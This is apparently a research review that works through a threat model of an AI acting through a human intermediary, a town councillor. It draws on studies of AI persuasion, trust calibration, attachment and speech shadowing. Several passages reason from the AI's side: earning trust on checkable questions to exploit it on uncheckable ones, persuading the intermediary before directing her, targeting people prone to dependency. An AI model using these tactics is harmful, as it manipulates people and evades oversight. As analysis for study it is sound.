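If an AI advises only occasionally, it may have to put its whole case into a single text for the councillor to send. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how much less persuasive a single message is than a conversation. Some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message, which had an effect of 6.1 points when written by GPT-4o and 6.9 points when written by GPT-4.5. Conversations with the same models, which lasted nine minutes on average, were more persuasive by 2.9 and 3.6 points respectively.

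In both cases, the single message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, even though a person can read it in a minute. This suggests that a drafted letter can carry much of an AI's persuasive power even if the AI never sees the reply. But the letter may not preserve two thirds of the AI's advantage over the councillor, because she can also write letters. If she could achieve 6 points with her own letter, the AI's draft would add almost nothing.

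The participants also knew they were in a study and had to read the message. A busy colleague can more easily leave an email unopened than ignore someone standing at their desk.

A smaller study, *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), found no clear benefit from conversation. Its 200 Hebrew-speaking participants either chatted on Telegram about five policy questions or read a paragraph on each. The chat partner or author was a human for half of them and GPT-4 for the other half. People changed 19.2% of their yes-or-no answers after chatting with GPT-4 and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs. They changed 23.6% after chatting with a human and 21.2% after reading human-written paragraphs.

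The disagreement has several possible explanations. Havin and Kleinman had only 50 people in each group, and a yes-or-no question can't detect a shift from strong to weak opposition. Their bot also gave short replies in the user's own style, so its conversations probably contained fewer facts than those in the *Science* study. If AI conversation is persuasive because of the facts it contains, a chatty bot that divides its conversation among five topics should have little advantage over a well-written paragraph. Hölbling and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between conversations and single messages, but they had only 12 estimates to compare.

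The *Science* study is by far the largest of the three and the only one to assign the same model to both formats with thousands of participants, so its estimate deserves the most weight. The benefit of conversation also depends on who answers the target's objections, because the AI gains by responding to each one with new information. None of these experiments tested what happens when the councillor sends her colleague the AI's letter and then handles the objections herself.

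The councillor might be able to make up for this with her knowledge of her colleagues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested something related by giving models information about the person they were talking to, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion. This raised the effect by only 0.43 points on average, but such facts are much less than what the councillor knows from her long acquaintance with her colleagues.

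### Which targets move

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller for some kinds of people. Of 14 characteristics, including demographic, political and psychological ones, only two made a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

The AI's lead was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. It was 7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 points at the 75th. This would make sense if the lead comes from the information the AI gives, since informed people have heard more of it before. Town councillors who have argued about a piece of land for months know far more about it than almost anyone in the study knew about their issue, so the AI's lead might shrink further with them.

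The other was their initial opinion. The lead was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of agreement with the AI's position and 3.7 among those at the 75th. This is partly because somebody who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can move up by only 10, but it also means that opponents could still be persuaded. Other experiments found the same pattern. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on research into election campaigns, chatbots were better at persuading people who opposed a candidate than at strengthening the support of those already in favour.

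These results suggest that an AI can win over opponents, though perhaps less easily outside the studies. The participants had nothing at stake in their answers, whereas a councillor who has publicly voted against the lease will look inconsistent if she changes sides.

### How long the change lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with participants from all four experiments. A median of 10 months had passed since the conversations in the first two experiments, and 5 months since those in the third. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. The follow-up was not preregistered, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the main results.

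Studies that followed up sooner found that more of the effect remained. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, and the election research found that about a third did. If people lost 60% of the remaining attitude change every month, only 1% would be left after five months, so the studies together suggest that people lose most of the change early and keep a small part of it much longer. This pattern is only a rough guide, because the studies tested different models and issues.

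How much the fading matters depends on the AI's plan. A colleague needs to support the lease only on the day of the vote, so the AI can have the conversation the evening before. But the councillor has to stay convinced for as long as she is working on the AI's behalf. If the AI persuades her in January and never speaks to her again, she may have lost most of her enthusiasm by summer. An AI that relies on an intermediary for a long campaign therefore has a reason to keep in touch, even if the intermediary needs no help with what to say.

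### Donations

The fourth experiment measured donations. Each target received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

In the results published in June 2026, the AI raised the average gift by 17.2 pence relative to the control conversation and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence, a difference of 10.8 pence (interval 6.4 to 15.1). The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. Targets rated it above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging a donation, including six that its instructions had not mentioned. The largest difference was in getting people to form a definite plan to give.

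In contrast, Maier and colleagues found that a chatbot with no goal of its own made no detectable difference to how much people gave. The comparison suggests that an AI's ability to change behaviour depends heavily on whether it is trying to, although the two studies also used different models, charities and amounts of money.

A pound is not much to give away. When the researchers gave people another £1 at the follow-up, a median of four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect on donations. An intermediary who has to risk her political standing or her job faces a much larger decision, and may have to make it repeatedly.

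### Beyond paid strangers typing

All the targets in the 2026 experiments were volunteers who had agreed to have a conversation and received about £12 an hour. Outside a study, most people will not spend 14 minutes arguing about pensions with a stranger. The experiments may therefore overstate how well the AI could persuade people in the town on its own, because the councillor's colleagues would listen to her but might not reply to a chatbot.

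The chat software also put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. They couldn't paste in prepared answers, and they couldn't start typing until the target had replied. The researchers had good reason to ban pasting, since some of the human persuaders would otherwise have used AI. But they thereby deliberately excluded the mixture of human and AI that matters most for an intermediary. A canvasser with a file of prepared paragraphs might have closed some of the gap without any live help.

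Text may also favour the AI because it prevents a person from showing sincerity with her face and voice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues accept that humans may do better in courtrooms or negotiations, where their standing also counts. But they cite earlier research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages as text.

There is a little evidence that AI can persuade by voice. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) included 24 people who talked aloud with a language model for four turns, and their beliefs moved significantly more than those of people in control conversations. They could also see a transcript, and there was no human persuader for comparison. Each audio clip was limited to 30 seconds, or about 75 words. That is close to the message length at which AI stopped being more persuasive than humans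 in text, so the two might well be equally persuasive by voice under the same rules.

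## Experiments with repeated advice

Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of one political conversation fades within months, so an AI that wants the councillor's help with a long campaign has to keep talking to her. More contact might give it more influence, but not always of the same kind. She may come to accept its arguments for the lease (persuasion), get used to taking its answers without checking them (reliance), or grow fond of it and miss it when it is gone (what psychologists call attachment). Any of these could make her more willing to act for the AI, but they don't always increase together, and most studies measure only one or two.

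### An assistant that is always right, or never

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people adjust to an AI's track record. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants got about half the questions right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, spending up to five minutes on each question, and answered them again.

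The first four conversations established the assistant's track record. The researchers instructed it to argue for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the main measure was how often participants switched answers. Some participants received feedback, meaning they saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the others never learned it.

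The four experiments had 123, 128, 420 and 386 participants. The table shows the percentage who switched to the adviser's answer in the last conversation. It leaves out participants in the third experiment who had no conversation and those in the fourth who gave advice.

| Experiment | People advised | Adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
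| 1 | 123 | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | AI | Yes | 67% | n/a | 21% |
| 3 | 97 | AI | No | 38% | n/a | 48% |
| 4 | 140 | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | n/a |
| 4 | 123 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | n/a |

The rates in the first two experiments are so high partly because participants had been unsure about the last question. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The third experiment was a harder test because the assistant had to talk each person out of the correct answer they had given with the most confidence (95% on average). The researchers also assigned feedback at random in this experiment, whereas the first two had taken place at different times.

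With feedback, people followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one, which had always been wrong, 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time. With groups of about 50 people, that 10-point difference could easily be chance, so the safer conclusion is that an assistant's record had no detectable effect without feedback.

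People without feedback noticed some of the errors. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. But they didn't become more sceptical of the assistant afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. A councillor who knows the site might similarly reject a false claim about its drainage and still believe what the AI tells her about the developer's finances.

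### Why trust fell more than it grew

People followed the assistant readily from the start, although the researchers had expected them to be wary at first and to defer to it once it had proved reliable. In people's first conversations with the AI in the fourth experiment, it persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, which left little room for that share to rise.

In the first experiment, which gave participants feedback, the success rate of the assistant that was right half the time fell from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth, and that of the always-wrong assistant fell from 56% to 35%. The helpful assistant's rate rose from 80% to 95%. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the rates didn't change systematically. People seem to assume at first that an AI is competent and to lower their opinion of it only when shown that it was wrong.

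People who catch an AI assistant making errors may still trust it too much. After four confirmed errors, participants in the first experiment rated the assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% took its advice on the last question, where they were unsure of their own answer. They also couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or deliberately misleading them, and rated the two about equally likely. A councillor who catches her AI in several errors might conclude that it is careless when it is actually working against her.

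"Trust" may also be too simple a name for what people showed in their first conversations. Half of the third experiment tested this by replacing the conversation with a hint, a single message that named an answer and gave no reasons. Anyone who switches after a hint is relying on the source, because the hint contains no argument. Without feedback, only 19% of people switched after a hint from the helpful assistant and 16% after one from the unhelpful assistant. Conversation roughly doubled the first rate and tripled the second, so much of the AI's early success seems to have come from its arguments. However, the instructions said the hint came from "an experimental AI assistant", which may have made some people less willing to follow it.

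With feedback, 25% followed the helpful hints and 6% the unhelpful ones, a gap of 19 points, compared with 46 points in conversation. The researchers compared these effects using odds, the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. A good record multiplied the odds by about five for hints and about eight for conversations, and their main test found no significant difference between the two effects. A good record and a good argument therefore seem to help separately, and there is little sign that talking to a reliable assistant builds a kind of trust that a reliable hint doesn't.

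### Feedback as protection

Feedback protected people from the assistant that was always wrong, but it may have made them more vulnerable to the one that had been right. In the third experiment, the helpful assistant's fifth answer was false. That answer persuaded 67% of the people who had seen the assistant's first four answers confirmed, and 38% of those who hadn't. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, but the 29-point difference is about three times its standard error.

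The fourth experiment provides weak evidence in the same direction. When Jones and colleagues compared conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be arguing for the truth, the AI's success rate rose from 74% without a record to 90% with a good one. This analysis was also exploratory, and the rise was no longer significant with a different baseline.

These results give some support to the argument that an assistant can earn trust on questions its users can check and use that trust on questions they can't. The councillor would get prompt feedback in much of her work. If the AI predicts how a colleague will vote, she will know by the end of the meeting whether it was right. She may not find out for twenty years whether the lease is good for the town, and by then other things will have affected the outcome.

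To use trust in this way, the AI has to stick to its goal. The OpenAI models in these experiments abandoned their assigned position in 0.8% of first conversations and 9.0% of fifth conversations. Part of the increase comes from the experimental design, because the fifth conversation always involved a disagreement. Newer models may also no longer have this problem. GPT-4.5 abandoned its position in some conversations in each of the first three experiments, but GPT-5 did so in none of its 702 conversations in the fourth.

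### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, some participants received advice from GPT-5 and others from another participant, without being told which. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, participants' final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A good record helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisers. In the last conversation, it raised the AI's success rate from 55% to 90%, while the human advisers' increase from 45% to 51% was not significant.

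The human advisers were not experts. They had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, often on a question they had got wrong themselves. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the AI. Someone who gives the right answer with a confused explanation may not get much credit when the answer proves correct. The comparison therefore shows that people prefer an articulate AI to an uninformed stranger, but the councillor might still prefer her husband, or a colleague whose judgement she has seen tested for years.

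An intermediary's own belief may also matter. In the last conversation, human advisers succeeded 43% of the time when they argued for a false answer they had chosen at the start, but only 26% of the time when they argued for one they had originally rejected. The effect of an adviser's own belief depended on whether the assigned answer was true. This pattern was statistically significant across all disagreements but narrowly missed significance in the last conversation alone (p = 0.051). If the pattern is real, an AI promoting a false claim is more likely to succeed through a councillor who believes the claim than through one who merely agrees to present it, so the AI has a reason to persuade her before directing her.

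### Who resisted

Confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when they were right. Combining the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI would persuade 82% of people who were right and 50% confident, but 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. Among people who were wrong, the same increase in confidence lowered the rate only from 83% to 77%. But confidence was a poor guide to who was right, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

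People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were harder to persuade. The AI's success fell by 3.9 points for each standard deviation increase in this trait. Self-rated expertise in the subject made no detectable difference. The researchers think this is because resisting a fluent argument takes a willingness to work through it, which people can lack even in subjects they know well.

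Of the persuasion tactics the researchers coded, flattery was the most consistently associated with success. When they considered all the tactics together, the odds of persuading someone were about 1.8 times as high with flattery. Because an AI might flatter people more once they start to agree, the researchers also analysed its opening message alone, adjusting for what the participant had said first, and found odds about 2.5 times as high. But they didn't assign flattery at random, so they couldn't establish that it caused the persuasion. GPT-5 was also very persuasive despite flattering people in only 8% of its conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

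In all these experiments, each participant had five short conversations in one sitting, which averaged 1.2 minutes each in the first experiment. The participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, and only these students were tested without feedback. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and few people have strong feelings about billiard balls. The experiments show how quickly an AI's record can change people's reliance on it, but a councillor would have months with her AI to develop habits that can't form in ten minutes.

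### Acting on personal advice

Switching an answer on a screen is also easier than changing something in one's life. Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied whether people acted on a chatbot's advice in their own lives. They estimated that a conversation about a personal problem raised reported uptake over the next two to three weeks by 16 points, with an interval from 10 to 22 points. Uptake in the control group was high partly because the chatbot made suggestions even when people only wanted to talk about their hobbies.

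The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions to see what would increase uptake. Asking it for more concrete steps or more attention to safety made no clear difference. Giving it personal information about the user raised uptake from 73.6% to 77.7%. The gain was small, but the chatbot had only users' questionnaire answers, and an AI that had talked to the councillor for months would have far more information.

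People were about as willing to follow important advice as trivial advice. Software rated each suggestion by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was, and uptake stayed above 60% even for the highest-rated ones. Uptake was 62% among people with the most severe problems. However, these were ordinary people with mostly ordinary problems, and the researchers did not assign the stakes at random. Uptake was higher among younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users. It was also higher in conversations where the chatbot flattered the user more, which agrees with what Jones and colleagues found.

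The advice did not make people better off. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, and by the follow-up the two groups felt the same. People who followed the advice reported feeling better than people who didn't, but the same was true of those who followed suggestions about their hobbies. Perhaps acting on any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps those who were ready to make a change would have improved anyway.

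This makes personal experience a poor substitute for the feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Somebody who feels better after taking a chatbot's advice will naturally think the advice helped. Only the comparison with the hobby group shows that it may not have, and people can't make that kind of comparison in their own lives.

### Weeks of daily conversation

Luettgau and colleagues studied one conversation per person. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a topic, either personal matters or government policy, and one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and encouraging of a relationship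 with the user. The researchers created them with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken its friendliness.

The warmer versions lost much of their initial appeal. On a scale from 0 to 100, people found them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Attachment, however, grew. People's sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all the versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Over the same month, they came to feel less understood by it.

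Reliance depended more on the subject of the conversations than on the chatbot's warmth. The researchers measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to bring their problems to the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. People who used the warmer versions scored 2.7 points higher than those who used the colder ones, while people who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than those who discussed policy. The gap between personal and policy conversations grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, even though people rated the personal conversations as less helpful on average. This is some of the best evidence that repeated contact increases an AI's influence over a person, at least when they discuss personal matters. An AI that discussed only planning law with the councillor might gain less influence from repeated contact.

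Individual responses varied widely around these averages. Liking and attachment both increased for 45% of participants and both declined for 18%. Another 23% became more attached to the chatbot while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm version also discussed personal matters. An AI that can choose among many intermediaries could focus on the people who respond this way.

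Kirk and colleagues also had 1,506 other people talk to the chatbot once and return a month later. Both groups could then take extra time to say goodbye to it. Among the daily users, 44% did, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of the people who had talked to it once. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Other trials have found weaker effects. *Tailored to you* followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Their views of its competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated contact, and personalisation mattered less. But everyone had all five conversations, so there was no comparison group without contact. The researchers also excluded anyone who missed a session, and those people may have liked the chatbot less.

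*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found no general rise in emotional dependence from week to week. Each standard deviation of extra daily use was associated with a rise in dependence of only 0.03 points, on the 1-to-5 scale described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a report on the same trial by OpenAI and MIT. Participants chose how long to talk, so dependence may have caused the extra use. The features that the researchers assigned at random, such as whether the chatbot had an engaging voice, had no detectable effect on dependence in the weekly analysis.

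Daily contact doesn't always become a habit either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later, when 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. The councillor may well lose interest in an AI that depends on her for a year-long campaign.

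### Attachment without agreement

Few of these trials tested whether long contact makes people easier to persuade. Kirk and colleagues came closest by asking about a belief that was not the assigned topic of the conversations. After a month, people who used the warmer versions were 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious than people who used the colder ones. A single conversation had no detectable effect. But people who had only one conversation answered a month after it, while the daily users had just finished, so the fading of the single conversation's effect could explain part of the difference.

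*Talk2AI* (2026) provides data for a more direct test. Each participant discussed one subject (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) with the same AI model every week for four weeks, and the researchers measured persuasion after every session. A study like this with a comparison group that discussed something unrelated could show whether a fourth conversation adds to the effect of the first three or mostly repeats it.

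Reliance might even grow because an AI doesn't try to persuade. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the chatbot affirmed what the participant wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it almost never challenged anyone outright. The more an adviser seemed to agree with people, the less manipulative they thought it was. A councillor who already supports the lease would find such a chatbot agreeable. To persuade a councillor who opposed the lease, the AI would at some point have to disagree with her, and it could lose some of the goodwill it had gained by agreeing.

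## Experiments in which a person delivers the machine's words

An AI that has won the councillor's trust still has to get its arguments to her colleagues. The most direct way is for her to sit across from a colleague, wearing an earpiece, and repeat what the AI says. Psychologists have tried this arrangement since the 1970s, first with a person supplying the words and later with a chatbot. The speakers had agreed to repeat whatever they heard, so the results are about how people deliver the words, not whether they would obey.

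### Speech shadowing

Speech shadowing means repeating someone's words aloud while still listening to them. *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (Corti, 2015) describes a typical set-up. A camera and microphone send the conversation to a soundproof room, where a hidden person, the source, listens and speaks a reply. A radio transmitter sends the reply to a receiver in the shadower's pocket, and a wire loop under the shadower's clothes passes it to a flesh-coloured earpiece. The shadower repeats the reply aloud.

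According to Gillespie and Corti (2016) in *The Body That Speaks*, a practised speaker lags about 250 milliseconds, or roughly one syllable, behind the source. They compare the technique with teleprompters and speechwriters, which also let one person speak another's words but can't respond when a listener interrupts.

Shadowing is also easy to learn. The psychologist Stanley Milgram found that volunteers could do it convincingly in front of strangers after a few minutes of practice. It takes little mental effort because the speaker doesn't have to plan what to say, so she can attend to her face and hands.

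### Milgram's trials

Milgram, best known for his obedience experiments, spent much of the time from 1977 until his death in 1984 on speech shadowing. He called a speaker paired with a hidden source a cyranoid, after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which a poet gives a handsome, inarticulate nobleman the words to woo a woman. Milgram never published the work, and Corti reconstructed it from his papers and a recorded talk.

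In one trial, Milgram supplied the words for four speakers aged 16 to 32, who between them talked to 20 adults about personal and political questions. The listeners' comments gave no sign that they had noticed this. In another, panels of up to six teachers interviewed two boys aged 11 and 12 to judge their intelligence. Each boy answered for himself in some interviews and repeated Milgram's answers in others. Milgram then told the teachers that the interviews had a very unusual feature and asked them what it was, but none guessed. One had seen an earpiece and thought the boy might be hard of hearing.

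Milgram's words made the boys seem cleverer, but not as clever as a professor. The teachers placed one boy at eighth-grade level in art when he spoke for himself and at twelfth-grade level when he spoke for Milgram. In social studies he rose only from ninth grade to tenth. Milgram attributed the limited gains to the teachers' questions. He had hoped to talk about Freud and Wittgenstein, but some teachers kept to fractions and parts of speech because they thought they were talking to a child. A source can show only the knowledge that listeners ask the speaker about. The councillor's colleagues would ask her about budgets and drainage, so an AI making a case about land through her would have more chance to show relevant knowledge.

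Milgram seems never to have analysed most of his data systematically, and his account relies on selected remarks. His trials are therefore more useful as demonstrations than as measurements.

### The controlled replication

Corti and his supervisor, Alex Gillespie, ran controlled versions of both trials. In the first, 40 adults each talked for ten minutes with a man they believed to be another participant. He repeated the words of a woman in another room to 20 of them, chosen at random, and spoke for himself with the rest. Afterwards, 17 of the 20 who had heard the woman's words agreed that he had spoken his own thoughts, compared with 19 of the other 20. Nobody in either group agreed that he had been repeating radio messages. Zero out of 20 is still compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 14%.

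The second experiment paired a 12-year-old boy with a 37-year-old professor of social psychology. Seventy-two adults formed panels of three to five, and each panel interviewed either the boy or the professor for 20 minutes about science, literature and politics. The interviewee gave either his own answers or those of the other, who was hidden. Coders who didn't know the arrangement rated the difficulty of the questions and the sophistication of the answers from 1 to 5. Other coders scored the panel members' written descriptions of the interviewee's intelligence from −1 to 1.

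| Source of the words | Speaker | Words per turn | Difficulty of questions | Sophistication of answers | Perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | Professor | 72 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 0.77 |
| Professor | Boy | 17 | 2.63 | 2.74 | 0.94 |
| Boy | Professor | 15 | 2.64 | 1.84 | −0.37 |
| Boy | Boy | 13 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 0.68 |

In each of the four groups, one of the 18 listeners agreed that the speaker had been repeating radio messages. Two of the groups had met someone speaking for himself, so these answers look like guesses.

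The table suggests that the professor's answers kept roughly half of their advantage when the boy delivered them. They scored 1.98 points higher than the boy's own answers when the professor spoke them, and 1.04 points higher when the boy repeated them. Much of the loss came from the answers being shorter. The professor found it hard to feed the boy long passages, and he thought the boy sometimes struggled to repeat complex sentences. An adult could probably repeat more than 17 words at a time. But Hackenburg and colleagues linked the AI's persuasive advantage to the number of facts it fits into a conversation, and relaying its words through an earpiece could reduce that number considerably.

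Listeners also judged the speaker by what they expected of someone his age. They described the boy as intelligent when he gave his own answers, but when the professor repeated the boy's answers, one listener thought the professor knew as much as a high-school graduate. Another, who heard the boy repeat the professor's words, wondered whether the boy knew what the big words meant. The councillor may face a harder test, because her colleagues would compare her with her usual self, whereas the listeners in these experiments had never met the speaker before.

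### Chatbots with human speakers

*A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) introduced the echoborg, a cyranoid whose words come from a computer program, and reported three experiments. The chatbots used were rudimentary. Cleverbot, the main one, based its replies on its past conversations with people online, and chatbots of that period often lost track of the conversation or failed to clear up misunderstandings.

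The first experiment was a Turing test, in which an interrogator talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Forty-one interrogators typed messages to both for ten minutes. Twenty-one of them read the replies as text. The other 20 heard two women speak the replies, and knew that both were only repeating what they received. All 21 interrogators who read the replies identified the human correctly, as did 18 of the 20 who heard them. The difference was not statistically significant. But on a scale from 1 to 10, interrogators rated the chatbot as more human when a woman spoke its words (4.05) than when they read them (2.14), though they did not rate the human higher when the replies were spoken.

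In the second experiment, Corti and Gillespie told 58 people that they would meet either someone relaying a chatbot's words or someone pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from Cleverbot. Of the 30 people who read its replies on a screen, 11 (37%) thought a person was pretending to be a chatbot. Of the 28 who heard them from a woman sitting opposite, 22 (79%) thought so. The replies were equally odd in both groups, but people who could see a human speaker tended to assume she had come up with them herself.

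The third experiment is the closest to the councillor's situation because the 41 participants had no reason to expect a machine and believed they were having a ten-minute conversation with another participant. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who read the replies (67%) said they felt they had been talking to a computer or robot, compared with 3 of the 20 who met a person who spoke the replies (15%).

However, 15 of those 20 suspected that she was acting or giving scripted answers. Hearing the strange replies from a person made people look for a human explanation, and some thought that the study was about shyness, or about conversation with people who have a disability. They rated her no more human-like than the text group rated the chatbot, and they felt less comfortable, averaging 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 5.5 for those who read the replies. Corti and Gillespie think that people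 expect more understanding from someone sitting in front of them, so a reply that makes no sense is more awkward. If a colleague suspected the councillor of reciting someone else's lines, that could be almost as damaging as the colleague learning the truth.

A study by Andrea Martin, one of Milgram's students, suggests that it also matters a lot whether listeners know about the arrangement. She showed people a video of a man answering questions in a stereotypically liberal or conservative way, and told some of them that he was repeating another person's words. She predicted that these viewers would still attribute the opinions to him, but her results didn't support this.

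### What has changed since 2015

Language models write much more convincing replies than earlier chatbots did. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that current models can pass a text test with one human and one machine. The test is like the text condition in which every interrogator recognised Cleverbot. Listeners would not need to assume that a speaker was shy or eccentric to explain a current model's replies. If such a model supplied the words, fewer listeners might suspect the speaker of acting, and the share might fall towards the level in Corti's replication with a human source, where only one listener in 20 thought the answers were scripted.

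AI systems imitate people less convincingly in speech than in writing. *Human or Machine?* (2026) collected 2,968 human judgements of conversations between 28 people and nine systems that listen and reply in speech, and none of the systems passed as human. An AI that can write like a person but can't yet talk like one could therefore seem more human if a person spoke its words.

The councillor might not make the AI's words seem much more human, though. In the 2015 Turing test, Cleverbot's replies made a better impression when a person spoke them, but the human's replies, which already seemed natural, did not. If an AI's words are equally natural, the councillor mainly adds her seat in the room and her colleagues' trust.

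### What the speaker still has to do

Listeners waited an average of four to six seconds for a reply in the conversations timed for *A truly human interface*. Most of the delay came from the equipment, because a researcher had to type the listener's words into the chatbot and then read its answer aloud. The pauses made the conversations less realistic, but Corti and Gillespie didn't measure how much this mattered. The models in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues began replying to text in under a second, so an up-to-date system could be much faster. But even a short pause before every answer might seem odd in a councillor who normally interrupts people.

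The speaker's tone depends partly on the voice in her ear. People who shadow speech tend to copy its stress and accent without meaning to. In the echoborg experiments, the voice belonged to the researcher, so the speakers had natural intonation to copy. *Improbotics* (2018) describes a form of improvised theatre that used a computer-generated voice instead. An operator typed in the context of the scene, chose one of up to four lines suggested by a chatbot, and sent it to a performer's headphones. A flat synthetic voice matters less on stage than in a conversation about a land deal, because an actor can exaggerate or get a laugh from a strange line.

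The speaker still controls her own gestures. With practice, she can shake her head as she says "no", even though she hears her words only a moment before she says them. Corti and Gillespie suggest that a program could eventually direct her movements too, by sending words to one ear and commands such as "smile" to the other.

Questions about the councillor's own life are harder for the AI to answer. Cleverbot had no consistent identity, so the researchers prepared answers in which it was Kim, a psychology student from London. Those few facts may be enough for a stranger, but a colleague might ask the councillor what she thought of Tuesday's meeting, and the AI can answer only if she has told it. She could reply in her own words and then return to the dictated ones. Milgram's films suggest that listeners might not notice the change. In one of them, he replaced the source every few minutes,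 and the woman talking to the speaker carried on as if nothing had happened, though this was a single demonstration with a stranger.

### Live help for persuaders

In 1979, Milgram asked the US National Science Foundation to fund a study of whether a speaker is more persuasive when repeating a hidden expert's words than when speaking unaided. In another proposed study, the speaker could choose when to add her own thoughts, which would have tested part of the range between dictated speech and occasional advice. The foundation rejected the proposal twice. His university later gave him a small grant, but it is unclear whether he ran either study.

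Corti points out a flaw in the persuasion study. The assisted speaker has better words than the unassisted one, but she is also repeating someone else's, so the comparison mixes two effects. Adding a group in which the speaker repeats a second non-expert's words would separate them. Comparing that group with the unassisted speakers would show how much relaying words reduces persuasion, and comparing it with the expert's group would show how much the expert's words increase it.

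More recent experiments have given speakers live help from language models through augmented-reality glasses. *SEAR* (2025) covers 180 face-to-face conversations among 60 people in settings such as a simulated networking event. One person in each conversation played an attacker using social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access. In one condition, attackers had no technology. In another, the glasses gave them a language model that could draw on the target's face and voice. The third added a software agent to handle the social side of the conversation.

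The table in the council example needs a comparison between assisted and unassisted speakers. *SEAR* had no control conversation, so we can't estimate a persuasive effect from it. Participants alternated between attacker and target, so many targets may have known what the glasses were for. The model was also small enough to run on a desktop server with one graphics card.

*PhySE* (2026) describes a later system of this kind, which prompts the attacker turn by turn and uses psychological theory to adapt its prompts. The researchers collected 360 assisted conversations and claim that the adaptation substantially improves performance. They also consider *SEAR* too weak for reliable use. They have an incentive to say this because they developed a rival system, but their criticism is still a reason not to assume that live suggestions make anyone a skilled manipulator.

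*The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026) examined live help from the speaker's side. Participants interviewed someone in person, first without AI and then with two kinds of live assistance, one restrained and one expressive. They believed the interviewee was real, but she was a trained research assistant who held back some of her answers so that they had something to probe for. This design suits the study's aim of learning how interviewers experience the help. It is less suitable for measuring whether the help works, because the unassisted interview always came first and people may improve with practice.

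Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes much more carefully, but they coached their debaters only before the conversations. The council example's estimate that the councillor gains 6 points by speaking the AI's words is therefore still a guess.

### Suggestions that change the writer

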